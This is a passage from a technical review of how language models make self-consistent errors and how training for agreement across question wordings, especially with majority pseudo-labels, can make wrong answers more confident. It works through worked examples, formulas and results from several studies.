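Tan and colleagues used the strict rule of 16 matching answers, with samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5. They counted errors on SciQ and TriviaQA for nine models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen 2.5 series and from 1 to 70 billion in the Llama series. As model size increased, the number of errors that varied between samples fell sharply, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

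The overconfidence rate therefore tends to rise with model size even if the number of consistent wrong answers does not. A developer who tests a training method on a small model can't assume that a larger one will have the same rate before training.

Reasoning before answering has a similar effect. Reasoning models usually differ from other models in their training data and size as well, which makes the cause hard to isolate. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a model whose reasoning mode users can switch on and off without changing its parameters. The study compared the two modes at 8 and 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with eight samples per problem. For each problem with at least two wrong samples, Althoubi computed a collision index:

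$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ is the number that give answer $a$. The index is the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. If six samples are wrong and split four to two, the index is 14/30, or 0.47. If all six match, it is 1.

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on competition mathematics and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. Reasoning also made the model more accurate, so it failed on different sets of problems in the two modes, and the problems it still got wrong with reasoning might have had more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data, by a median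 of 0.12. The evidence comes from only two sets of parameters, and many of the individual comparisons have wide error margins.

Reasoning also lowered the average failure rate, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%. A model can thus make fewer errors while the remaining ones become more alike, so its overconfidence rate may rise as its confident-error rate falls.

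A result from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* seems to conflict with this. When gpt-4.1-mini was prompted to reason step by step on GPQA, the consistent share of its wrong majority answers fell from about 48% to 39%. But the two measures differ, since agreement counts all samples and the collision index only compares wrong ones with each other. The reasoning also came from a prompt, not from training. Either way, the baseline depends on the mode, so a developer should measure it in the mode people will use.

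### Whether a second model makes the same errors

Across four models and two datasets, the entropy detector that Tan and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, no better than chance. Token probability doesn't depend on disagreement between samples, but it also did poorly, at 0.46 to 0.63.

A different model may still catch such an error. When Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one on only 9.6% of the questions. Tan and colleagues used this gap to build a cross-model probe. An ordinary probe is a small neural network that learns, from answers already marked right or wrong, to recognise errors in a model's internal activations. Their method also passes the question and answer through a second model, the verifier, and trains another probe on the verifier's activations. The final error score is

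$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\mathcal{M}} + \lambda\, s_{\mathcal{V}}$$

where $s_{\mathcal{M}}$ comes from the model that answered and $s_{\mathcal{V}}$ from the verifier. They chose the weight $\lambda$ that worked best on separate validation data. The combined score detected self-consistent errors better than the ordinary probe in all 16 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87, or from 0.73 to 0.83 when the probes had learned from trivia questions instead.

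The gain may come more from the verifier's ability than from its independence. In a test on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, the ordinary probe scored 0.83. A 70-billion-parameter Llama verifier raised this to 0.88, and a 72-billion-parameter verifier from the same Qwen series raised it to 0.87. With the Qwen verifier, the best $\lambda$ was 1, so the score did not use the original model's activations.

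Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, also found that accuracy matters more than independence. They had 15 open models judge true and false claims and measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

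$$\text{false agreement} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. False agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept, is then 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. In the study, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different kind of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them.

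When two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. If they chose at random among three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more matches than that, especially between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

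These figures are compatible with the 9.6% overlap because the denominators differ. The 87% is calculated only over models that failed, while the 9.6% is calculated over every question on which the first model made a self-consistent error, including those the second model got right. A second model often exposes an error by answering correctly, but when the two models agree, both may be wrong in the same way.

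Models share some wrong answers because hard questions are hard for every model. In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors, about 3.5 times the 45 expected if they failed independently. That comparison is too weak because it ignores difficulty. The GPQA audit uses a better test, which includes only questions that both models got wrong and adjusts for each model's tendency to choose certain letters. By that test, gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, or 71%, against an expected 38%. The sample is small, but difficulty alone can't explain why the models chose the same option.

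### Why some errors are stable

Tan and colleagues do not establish what causes self-consistent errors. They suggest that the cause may be common misconceptions in the training data or biases that models acquire in later supervised training.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) directly tested the effect of errors in training data by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one set, while in another all errors for a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution half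 of the combined probability.

With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the time. With the false rule, it did so 48.8% of the time, so it had no preference for the truth. The difference persisted in models of up to 3 billion parameters, which gave the correct solution about 55% to 57% of the time with random errors and 49% to 51% with the false rule. When the false rule supplied 80% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

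This could explain why a widespread misconception produces stable errors. People who guess at Australia's capital may name many cities, but those who share the misconception all write "Sydney", and nothing about such a regular pattern would lead a model to give it less weight. The evidence is limited, though, because the models were far smaller than commercial ones and most of the tests used artificial mathematics. With one false rule of a different design, some probability did shift to the correct solution. Krestnikov first proposed that models prefer whatever compresses best, but withdrew this explanation after two experiments failed to support it.

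A model can be confidently wrong about a question it is able to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) examined false answers to questions that the models could answer correctly in other circumstances. The models gave between 9% and 43% of these false answers with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that some confident errors recur across different settings, so they aren't just due to chance in sampling.

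On multiple-choice questions, a model may consistently prefer a position or a letter. When the GPQA audit shuffled the options of 48 questions, the majority answer kept the same content for only 56% of questions with gpt-4.1 and 35% with gpt-4.1-mini. Both models chose "D" about 15% of the time instead of 25%. But letter preference may matter less for other models. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found a preference for certain letters across 24 models, but the result depended on one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. In the finance study's option-reordering test, all 136 consistent errors kept the same content in every order, so position can't explain them.

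Wrong answer keys, like the matching mistakes described earlier, make some confident correct answers look like confident, stable errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model of test questions to flag suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong or debatable answer, compared with 3% of the others, and such mistakes often carry over from old benchmarks to new ones. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that the share of mislabelled or badly written questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was larger than the error rate that developers report for leading models.

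Faulty answer keys distort the baseline most when a model gets few questions wrong. A model that scores 95% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond gets only about ten wrong. If three of those ten have faulty keys and the model answers all three consistently, they account for about 30 percentage points of the overconfidence rate.

### Agreement still predicts correctness on average

Consistency is still useful evidence that an answer is correct, even where most errors are consistent. In the finance study, 5.8% of high-consistency answers were wrong, compared with 33.7% of the rest. Most errors were consistent only because about 90% of all answers were. Keeping just the high-consistency answers would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8% but leave 1,213 of the 2,014 errors.

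Mehta's agents were right on 82–87% of questions when they behaved consistently and on 41–65% when they did not. On the hard questions, consistent cases at first seemed less accurate than inconsistent ones for three of the four models, but under a more lenient scoring rule they were 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate for all four. In the GPQA and AIME audit, agreement correlated positively with correctness in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the correlations were weak to moderate (0.20 to 0.59).

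How well agreement predicts correctness depends on the model. For gpt-4.1 on GPQA, 52% of all majority answers were wrong, compared with 48% of those with high agreement, so agreement added almost nothing. For gpt-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 42% and 28%. Mehta found that, after accounting for difficulty, consistency still predicted accuracy clearly for Gemini 3 Pro and weakly for GPT-5 and Llama, but not for Claude.

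The good average results are compatible with the failures that Tan and colleagues report, because AUROC is an average over pairs of right and wrong answers and so depends on the mix of errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, an entropy detector scored 0.88 on errors that vary and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. With those scores, its overall AUROC would be about 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent and about 0.63 if three-fifths were. Training that turns varying errors into consistent ones would therefore weaken the detector even if accuracy stayed the same.

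A link between consistency and reliability within one model does not mean that more consistent models are more reliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and later to judge whether it had that property. Models that more often agreed with their own earlier output also reproduced more physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. Ten models are too few to settle this, but the result is a reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone.

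Average accuracy also doesn't show how voting affects individual questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared majority voting with single samples for two small models on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. The second model's accuracy was already close to chance without voting. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of its samples and one particular wrong answer in 60%, a vote over many samples will almost always pick that wrong answer.

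## How training for agreement makes a wrong answer more certain

A developer can make a model's answers more consistent across different wordings of a question by training them towards either their average or the most common answer. Both methods increase agreement, but the choice between them largely determines how confident the model becomes when it is wrong.

### Averaged and majority targets

Suppose a developer asks a model the same question in three wordings, and the question has one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. The model's probabilities for the correct answer are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, so its probabilities for the wrong answer are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7.

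An averaged target is the mean of these probabilities. For the wrong answer it is (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3, or about 0.53, and successful training brings the answer's probability to that value for all three wordings. A majority pseudo-label depends only on which answer is more probable for each wording. The wrong answer is more probable for two of the three, so it becomes the label for all three, and training pushes its probability towards 1.

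| | Wrong answer, wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Averaged target | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Majority pseudo-label | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 | near 0 |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, training on either target brings agreement to 100% but makes the model wrong on the first wording, which it used to answer correctly. The two targets lead to different token probabilities, however. With a threshold of 0.8, the model made one confident error before training, on the second wording. It makes none after training on the average and three after training on the pseudo-label.

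Entropy shows where the doubt goes. If $p_v$ stands for the model's probabilities on wording $v$, the entropy of the average is never lower than the average of the entropies:

$$H\Big(\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{v} p_v\Big) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{v} H(p_v)$$

In this case the two sides are 0.69 and 0.48, and the gap of 0.21 measures how much the wordings disagree. Averaging turns disagreement between wordings into uncertainty about the answer under each wording. A label that names one answer has zero entropy, and it is the same label whether the vote was two to one or three to zero.

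The usual loss function, cross-entropy, then moves the model all the way to its target. For a target $t$ and model probabilities $q$, it is

$$-\sum_a t_a \log q_a$$

and it is lowest when $q$ equals $t$. The pressure on each answer's score is the difference $t_a - q_a$. With the averaged target, upward pressure on the wrong answer stops at 0.53. With the pseudo-label, $t_a$ is 1, so the pressure stops only at complete certainty.

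Developers use both kinds of target. Hejabi and colleagues train on a strict-majority label, and they describe an earlier method, swarm distillation, as pulling the model's predictions for all wordings towards their average.

The average of a wrong answer's probabilities across wordings can't exceed the highest of them, but training toward it can still make the answer more certain in some wordings. If a wrong answer has probability 0.99 in two wordings and 0.50 in a third, the average is 0.83, and the third wording now produces a confident error too. A loss that only measures the distance between the probabilities for different wordings, like Sadanandan and Behzadan's divergence, gives even less protection because it sets no target.

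### How the targets compare in experiments

The cleanest comparisons come from training on human votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images in which many people sorted each image into one of ten categories. Classifiers trained on the share of votes for each category had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.019, and those trained on the majority label had 0.070. Accuracy was similar, at 86.9% and 85.7%.

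The researchers also drew one label per image at random, in proportion to the human votes, and redrew it before each pass through the data. The ECE was again 0.019, so single-answer labels don't harm calibration if, over time, each answer appears as often as the votes imply. When they kept the same random label for 5, 10 or 50 passes, the classifiers' predictions matched the votes less and less well, and a majority label stays the same throughout training.

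Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, found a similar pattern with text. In one of their datasets, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on the shares of votes was 55.3% accurate, compared with 51.8% for one trained on majority labels, and its entropy correlated more strongly with human disagreement (0.28 against 0.13). On their other two datasets, accuracy was about the same with either target.

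People often disagree about an image or a sentence because it is ambiguous, so a divided target is arguably right. But a question about the capital of Australia has one correct answer. If a model divides its answers between Sydney and Canberra, the ideal target is certainty about Canberra, and the averaged target is only the better of two imperfect choices.

Evidence from models' own outputs is less favourable to averaging. *Guarding the Meaning* compared three targets for training six guard models on paraphrases. Using the mean safety score of the paraphrases as the target left the average ECE unchanged at 0.273, and using the median raised it to 0.287. Only the third target improved calibration, lowering the average ECE to 0.242. It uses a low percentile of the scores when a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, and a high percentile when a few score much lower.

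Training on the mean also pushed scores towards "safe" and slightly lowered accuracy. Two of the six models, from IBM's Granite Guardian series, were already well calibrated, and all three targets made their calibration worse. Training on the mean raised the smaller model's ECE from 0.047 to 0.137. An averaged target avoids the built-in push towards certainty, but developers still have to measure its effect on calibration.

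### Training on a model's own samples

Training a model on its own answers doesn't have to make it more certain. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that if the answers are exact random samples from the model, the expected change is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0$$

Here $p_\theta(y)$ is the model's probability for answer $y$. The model samples each answer in proportion to its probability, so the pushes towards different answers cancel out on average. The right-hand side is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

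In practice, the samples usually aren't exact. Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its answers, and repeated the process. In their standard set-up, the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% over four rounds. They traced most of the fall to training on each sampled answer twice, and the rest to a common sampling rule that cuts off the least likely words. When they removed both, entropy barely changed, going from 0.292 to 0.296 over four rounds, but they ran this version only once.

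A majority pseudo-label differs from exact sampling in both ways, and to a greater degree. It discards every answer except the most common one, and training teaches the model to give that answer for every wording of the question. In a single run, Sumit and colleagues also kept only the half of the answers the model was surest of, which made the model more overconfident than training on a random half did.

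### The feedback loop under a majority reward

In reinforcement learning, the majority answer can serve as a reward instead of a label. The model answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the majority earns 1 while the others earn 0. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use the known solution to this problem, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times an exponential of its reward $r$:

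$$p'(a) \propto p(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the wrong answer starts with probability 0.45, the correct one with 0.35 and all others together with 0.20, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The wrong answer is the majority answer, so the update multiplies its weight by $e^2$, or 7.39, to give 3.33. The other weights still total 0.55. Dividing by the sum, 3.88, gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.86 and the correct one 0.09. The wrong answer wins the next vote as well, and the update repeats from these new probabilities.

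| | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Others | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| After one full update | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| After two | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 7.39, whether it is right or wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward, gets a larger share of the next vote and so makes the pseudo-label "even more confidently wrong".

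The penalty can stop the loop only if the reference model stays fixed. In the table, each update starts from the model the last one produced, so a stronger penalty only slows the loop. With a $\beta$ of 2, each update multiplies the odds by 1.65 instead of 7.39. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, the best solution stays at 0.86 however long training lasts, or at 0.57 with a $\beta$ of 2.

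Chance also matters, because the vote is only a sample. With 64 answers, the correct one has roughly a one-in-six chance of winning the first vote in this example, and one full update would then raise its probability from 0.35 to 0.80. Real updates go only part of the way, so each vote matters less, and the more probable answer usually wins in the end. He et al. prove that the model converges on its first majority answer, right or wrong, if the majority never changes and every update raises that answer's probability.

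A softer reward slows the loop but does not stop it, because the most popular answer still gets the largest reward. One method listed by He and colleagues rewards each answer by its share of the samples instead of all or nothing. In the example, counting the other answers as one, the wrong answer would go from 0.45 to 0.52 and then to 0.64. Unlike an averaged target, this kind of reward does not let the model settle at its original level of doubt.

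He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding low entropy instead of agreement with the majority. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of its initial answer, whether right or wrong. On the other three, it changed two wrong answers to right ones and one right answer to a wrong one.

### Why accuracy can hide the change

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each asked in many wordings. On 70 of them, it answers correctly 75% of the time. On each of the other 30, it answers correctly 25% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. Overall, 60% of its answers are right, while its majority answer is right on 70 of the 100 questions.

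If training makes the model give its majority answer every time, accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and agreement from 75% to 100%. But with majority pseudo-labels, the model becomes nearly certain of every answer it still gets wrong. When confidence is measured by token probability, with a threshold of 80%, the overconfidence rate rises from zero to 100% and the confident-error rate from zero to 30%.

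The extra ten points of accuracy were available without any training. A majority vote over the untrained model's answers is also right on 70 questions, with an agreement of 75%, close to the true accuracy. Training teaches the model to give the majority answer but discards the information about how many of the original answers agreed with it.

In tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 answered GSM8K mathematics problems correctly 89.7% of the time on average across wordings, and its majority answer was right on 93.6% of questions. For all 13 models tested on this benchmark, the majority answer was more accurate than the average, by two to five points. Training GPT-4.1 to always give its majority answer would therefore add about four points of accuracy, but would leave it wrong in every wording on the other 6.4% of questions.

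On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, voting improved only GPT-4.1's accuracy, from 37.4% to 38.4%. The votes are over grades such as "incorrect", so different wrong answers are counted together, and the figures are only a rough guide to what training would do. They suggest that training might make a model more certain on hard factual questions with almost no gain in accuracy.

Sumit and colleagues measured such a change in confidence by rescaling their starting model's confidence to match its accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions, then applying the same rescaling after five rounds of training on its own answers. Accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but average confidence was now about five percentage points too high. On the 20% of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also found that overconfidence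 grew from round to round in three methods that train models on their own outputs.

Training that rewards known correct answers can also make a model overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training made Qwen3-8B more accurate on competition mathematics, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and its calibration got worse. To show that the agreement target caused a rise in confidence after consistency training, a developer therefore needs to compare the model with one that had similar training without the target.

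### When the same process helps

Training towards the majority helps when the majority answer is usually right, which is more likely when wrong answers are scattered. If the correct answer again has probability 0.35, but the other 0.65 is divided equally among 13 wrong answers, each wrong answer has 0.05 and the correct answer wins the vote. With the same $\beta$, its probability rises from 0.35 to 0.80 and then to 0.97. In the earlier example, it fell from 0.35 to 0.01 because one wrong answer had 0.45.

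A rule that requires more than half of the votes, like the one Hejabi and colleagues use, would skip both questions if the votes split this way. That would avoid the harm in one case but lose the gain in the other.

The condition tends to fail on hard questions. Liao and colleagues found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with the difficulty of the benchmark. Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's remaining errors more alike supports this, since errors that cluster on one answer can win a majority vote. A method that works well on easy questions may therefore do harm on hard ones, where people most need a sign of doubt.

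If single answers are right 80% of the time and the majority answer is right on 95% of questions, full training cuts the error rate from 20% to 5% but makes all the remaining errors confident. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how many of the original errors were already confident. If a tenth were, the confident-error rate rises from 2% to 5%, but if half were, it falls from 10% to 5%.

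### Disagreement as a warning

Before consistency training, a user can ask a question in several wordings and treat conflicting answers as a warning. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested how much this adds to sampling one wording repeatedly. For each question, they drew a fixed number of samples, either all from one wording or spread over several paraphrases. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning and how well this uncertainty score separated wrong answers from right ones. They call this calibration, but they used AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers.

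With six samples per question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.790 on trivia when all six came from one wording and 0.849 when each came from a different wording. With twelve samples, the score rose from 0.835 for one wording to 0.874 for four wordings with three samples each. On a second set of factual questions, six samples gave 0.668 with one wording and 0.696 with six. Paraphrasing didn't reduce accuracy, whereas raising the sampling temperature improved the ranking but reduced accuracy.

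The benefit depends on the model. Spreading twelve samples over six wordings raised the trivia score of the chat version of Llama 2 from 0.792 to 0.836, but raised that of the base version, which has had no chat training, only from 0.875 to 0.881. Cox and colleagues suggest that chat training makes a model's answers depend more on the exact wording. Developers are likely to use consistency training on chat models, where disagreement between wordings seems to be most informative.

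Cox and colleagues split the total variation in a model's answers into two parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{within wordings}} + U_{\text{between wordings}}$$

In the three-wording example, if the wrong answer counts as 1 and the correct one as 0, the total variance is 0.249, with 0.153 within wordings and 0.096 between them. Training on the average reduces the between-wording variance to zero and raises the within-wording variance to 0.249. Paraphrasing the question then reveals nothing extra, but repeated samples of any one wording still show the model's uncertainty. Training on the pseudo-label brings both variances close to zero, so neither paraphrasing nor repeated sampling reveals the uncertainty.

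Disagreement between wordings helped to find errors in the answers of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2's chat version, which suggests that it is not just noise. Training a model to remove this disagreement therefore makes some errors harder to detect. The loss is limited, because errors that were already the same in every wording could never be detected this way.

Methods that rely on variation between answers can't rank them once the answers stop varying. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gpt-4.1's agreement was at or near 100% on many GPQA questions. Used as a measure of confidence, that agreement had an ECE of 0.41, the worst of the 12 combinations in the audit. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, had an ECE of 0.22. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested a model with ordinary alignment training on 790 TruthfulQA questions. One method of grouping answers by meaning put all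 ten samples in the same group on 40% of the questions. Detectors based on sampling gave all of those questions the same score, so their AUROC on them was exactly 0.5.

The entropy of the model's token probabilities was still weakly informative there, with an AUROC of 0.603. Pseudo-label training pushes this entropy towards zero as well, so it may remove even that signal.

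## What fine-tuning for agreement across wordings does to accuracy

Fine-tuning experiments could test whether training for agreement makes a model both more accurate and more confident in its remaining errors. Most of them measure only agreement and accuracy, so they give good evidence about how those two change together but only indirect evidence about confidence.

### Swarm distillation

*Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method called swarm distillation. It picks two wordings of a question at random, samples an answer from the model's probabilities under one, and trains the model to give that answer a higher probability under the other. Each wording can take either role, and the training uses no correct answers. The experiments used 11 sets of classification questions, with 4 to 15 wordings each, and T0, a model trained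 to follow written task instructions, mostly in its 3-billion-parameter version.

Hejabi and colleagues prove that this pulls every wording towards the average. If $q_1, \dots, q_K$ are the model's probabilities under $K$ wordings and $p$ is the set of probabilities that training is adjusting, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, \bar q)$$

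where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\bar q$ is the average of the $q_i$. The last term doesn't depend on $p$, so training can only reduce the first, which is zero when $p$ equals the average. But the teachers' probabilities also change as the model trains, so the average can drift. It can drift as far as collapse, where the model gives the same label to every question and agreement is perfect.

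Zhou and colleagues guarded against collapse in two ways. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. They also saved copies of the model during training and chose between them by Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is pairwise agreement, and $\bar P_e$ is the agreement expected if the label for each wording were drawn at random from the model's overall label frequencies. If a model answers "yes" to half of the questions and its pairwise agreement is 90%, kappa is 0.80. If it answers "yes" 95% of the time and its agreement is 92%, kappa is only 0.16. Zhou and colleagues kept the copy of the model from the point in training after which kappa only fell.

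Fine-tuning raised average agreement across wordings (kappa) from 0.384 to 0.440. Accuracy, measured by averaging the model's probabilities over all wordings, rose on 9 of the 11 datasets. The largest gain was on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, from 64.6% to 75.2%. In a control run, the model was trained on each wording using only its own answers to that wording. Accuracy on RTE then reached 64.9%, so almost all of the gain there came from training on answers to other wordings. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage, the control run produced most of the gain.

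The exception was WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, where kappa rose from 0.255 to 0.462 while accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3%. Zhou and colleagues found that the model had beaten its starting accuracy partway through training, but selecting by kappa led them to choose a less accurate version. Kappa penalises a model for giving every example the same label, but not for agreeing on wrong answers. On two of the three rounds of ANLI, a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy instead rose by about four points while kappa fell.

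On the two datasets where Zhou and colleagues varied the number of unlabelled examples, ten were enough for a large gain, and further examples added little. Ten examples without answers can't teach a task, so this result fits the view of Pres and colleagues that consistency training constrains behaviour a model can already produce rather than teaching new behaviour.

Later results were less favourable. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, found that swarm distillation made performance more consistent but lower overall. Hejabi and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and pairwise agreement fell by 0.38 points on average. They suggest that averaging across wordings gives too much influence to those the model handles badly. These studies show that the original result doesn't carry over reliably, but they don't refute it,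 since they used different models and different rules for when to stop training.

Cao and colleagues also tried voting across wordings without any training. It raised Llama-2-70B-chat's score under its worst wording by 21.98 points, but lowered the average score of the 13-billion-parameter version by 6.71%. On GSM8K, voting helped all 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested. Whether the majority answer is a good training target therefore depends on the model and the task.

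### Flip-Flop Consistency

Hejabi and colleagues designed Flip-Flop Consistency (F2C) to increase agreement across wordings without reducing performance. The model answers every wording of each question. If more than half of the answers give the same label, that label becomes the pseudo-label $c^*$. Otherwise, training skips the question.

The main part of the loss is cross-entropy on the pseudo-label over all $V$ wordings:

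$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCE}} = -\frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \log p_v(c^*)$$

Here $p_v(c^*)$ is the probability of the pseudo-label under wording $v$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. The pseudo-label is a hard target, so the term pushes the model towards complete certainty.

The second part treats some wordings as more reliable than others. For each wording that voted for the pseudo-label, the method computes a margin, which is the log-likelihood of $c^*$ minus that of its strongest rival. The wordings with the largest margins form a confident group $T$, with a maximum size of two to seven depending on the dataset. All the others form a group $S$, whether they voted for a different label or voted for $c^*$ by a small margin. An alignment loss then pulls $S$ towards the average of $T$:

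$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flip}} = \frac{w}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_s \,\|\, \bar q_T\big)$$

The weight $w$ grows, within fixed limits, with the difference between the two groups' log-likelihoods for the pseudo-label. Another term draws the members of $T$ closer together. If all wordings agree and their median margin is large enough, there is no group $S$, and only the cross-entropy and this term apply.

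In the earlier example, the model gave the wrong answer probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 under three wordings. The wrong answer wins the vote two to one, and the last two wordings become the confident group, with an average of 0.75. The alignment loss pulls the wrong answer's probability under the first wording up from 0.1 towards 0.75, although the model gave the correct answer 0.9 under that wording, the highest probability of any answer in the example. Including the first wording would have lowered the average to 0.53. The cross-entropy term then pushes the wrong answer's probability under all three wordings beyond 0.75 towards 1.

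The alignment loss made little difference. Cross-entropy alone raised Qwen's pairwise agreement by 11.68 points, and the full method raised it by 11.62. The majority pseudo-label accounts for nearly all of F2C's effect, whether helpful or harmful.

Hejabi and colleagues tested F2C on the same 11 datasets as Zhou and colleagues, with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how often the model is right when it gives a label with the share of that label's questions it identifies. On Qwen, average pairwise agreement rose by 11.62 points, from 66.9% to 78.5%, and average F1 rose by 8.94 points, from 47.5 to 56.5. On Llama, agreement rose by 14.21 points and F1 by 7.98. The averages depend heavily on a few datasets. HellaSwag and the first round of ANLI account for more than half of Qwen's total gain in F1.

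Models trained on some wordings also became more consistent on wordings they had not seen. When Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen on one dataset and tested it on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations and agreement rose in 64. They left out three datasets as training sources because F2C had worked poorly on them, so the 80 combinations are a favourable selection.

F2C doesn't train on correct answers, but Hejabi and colleagues used them to decide when to stop training. They kept the checkpoint of each model with the highest F1 on labelled validation questions and set the method's parameters separately for each dataset. A developer without correct answers couldn't do this and might end up with a bad checkpoint, as Zhou and colleagues did on WSC.

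### Where agreement rose more than accuracy

The clearest failure was on WiC, a dataset for testing whether models can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Llama's agreement rose from 59.48% to 65.07%, but its F1 fell from 35.36 to 29.80. Qwen's agreement rose from 85.00% to 87.01%, but its F1 fell from 11.45 to 9.99.

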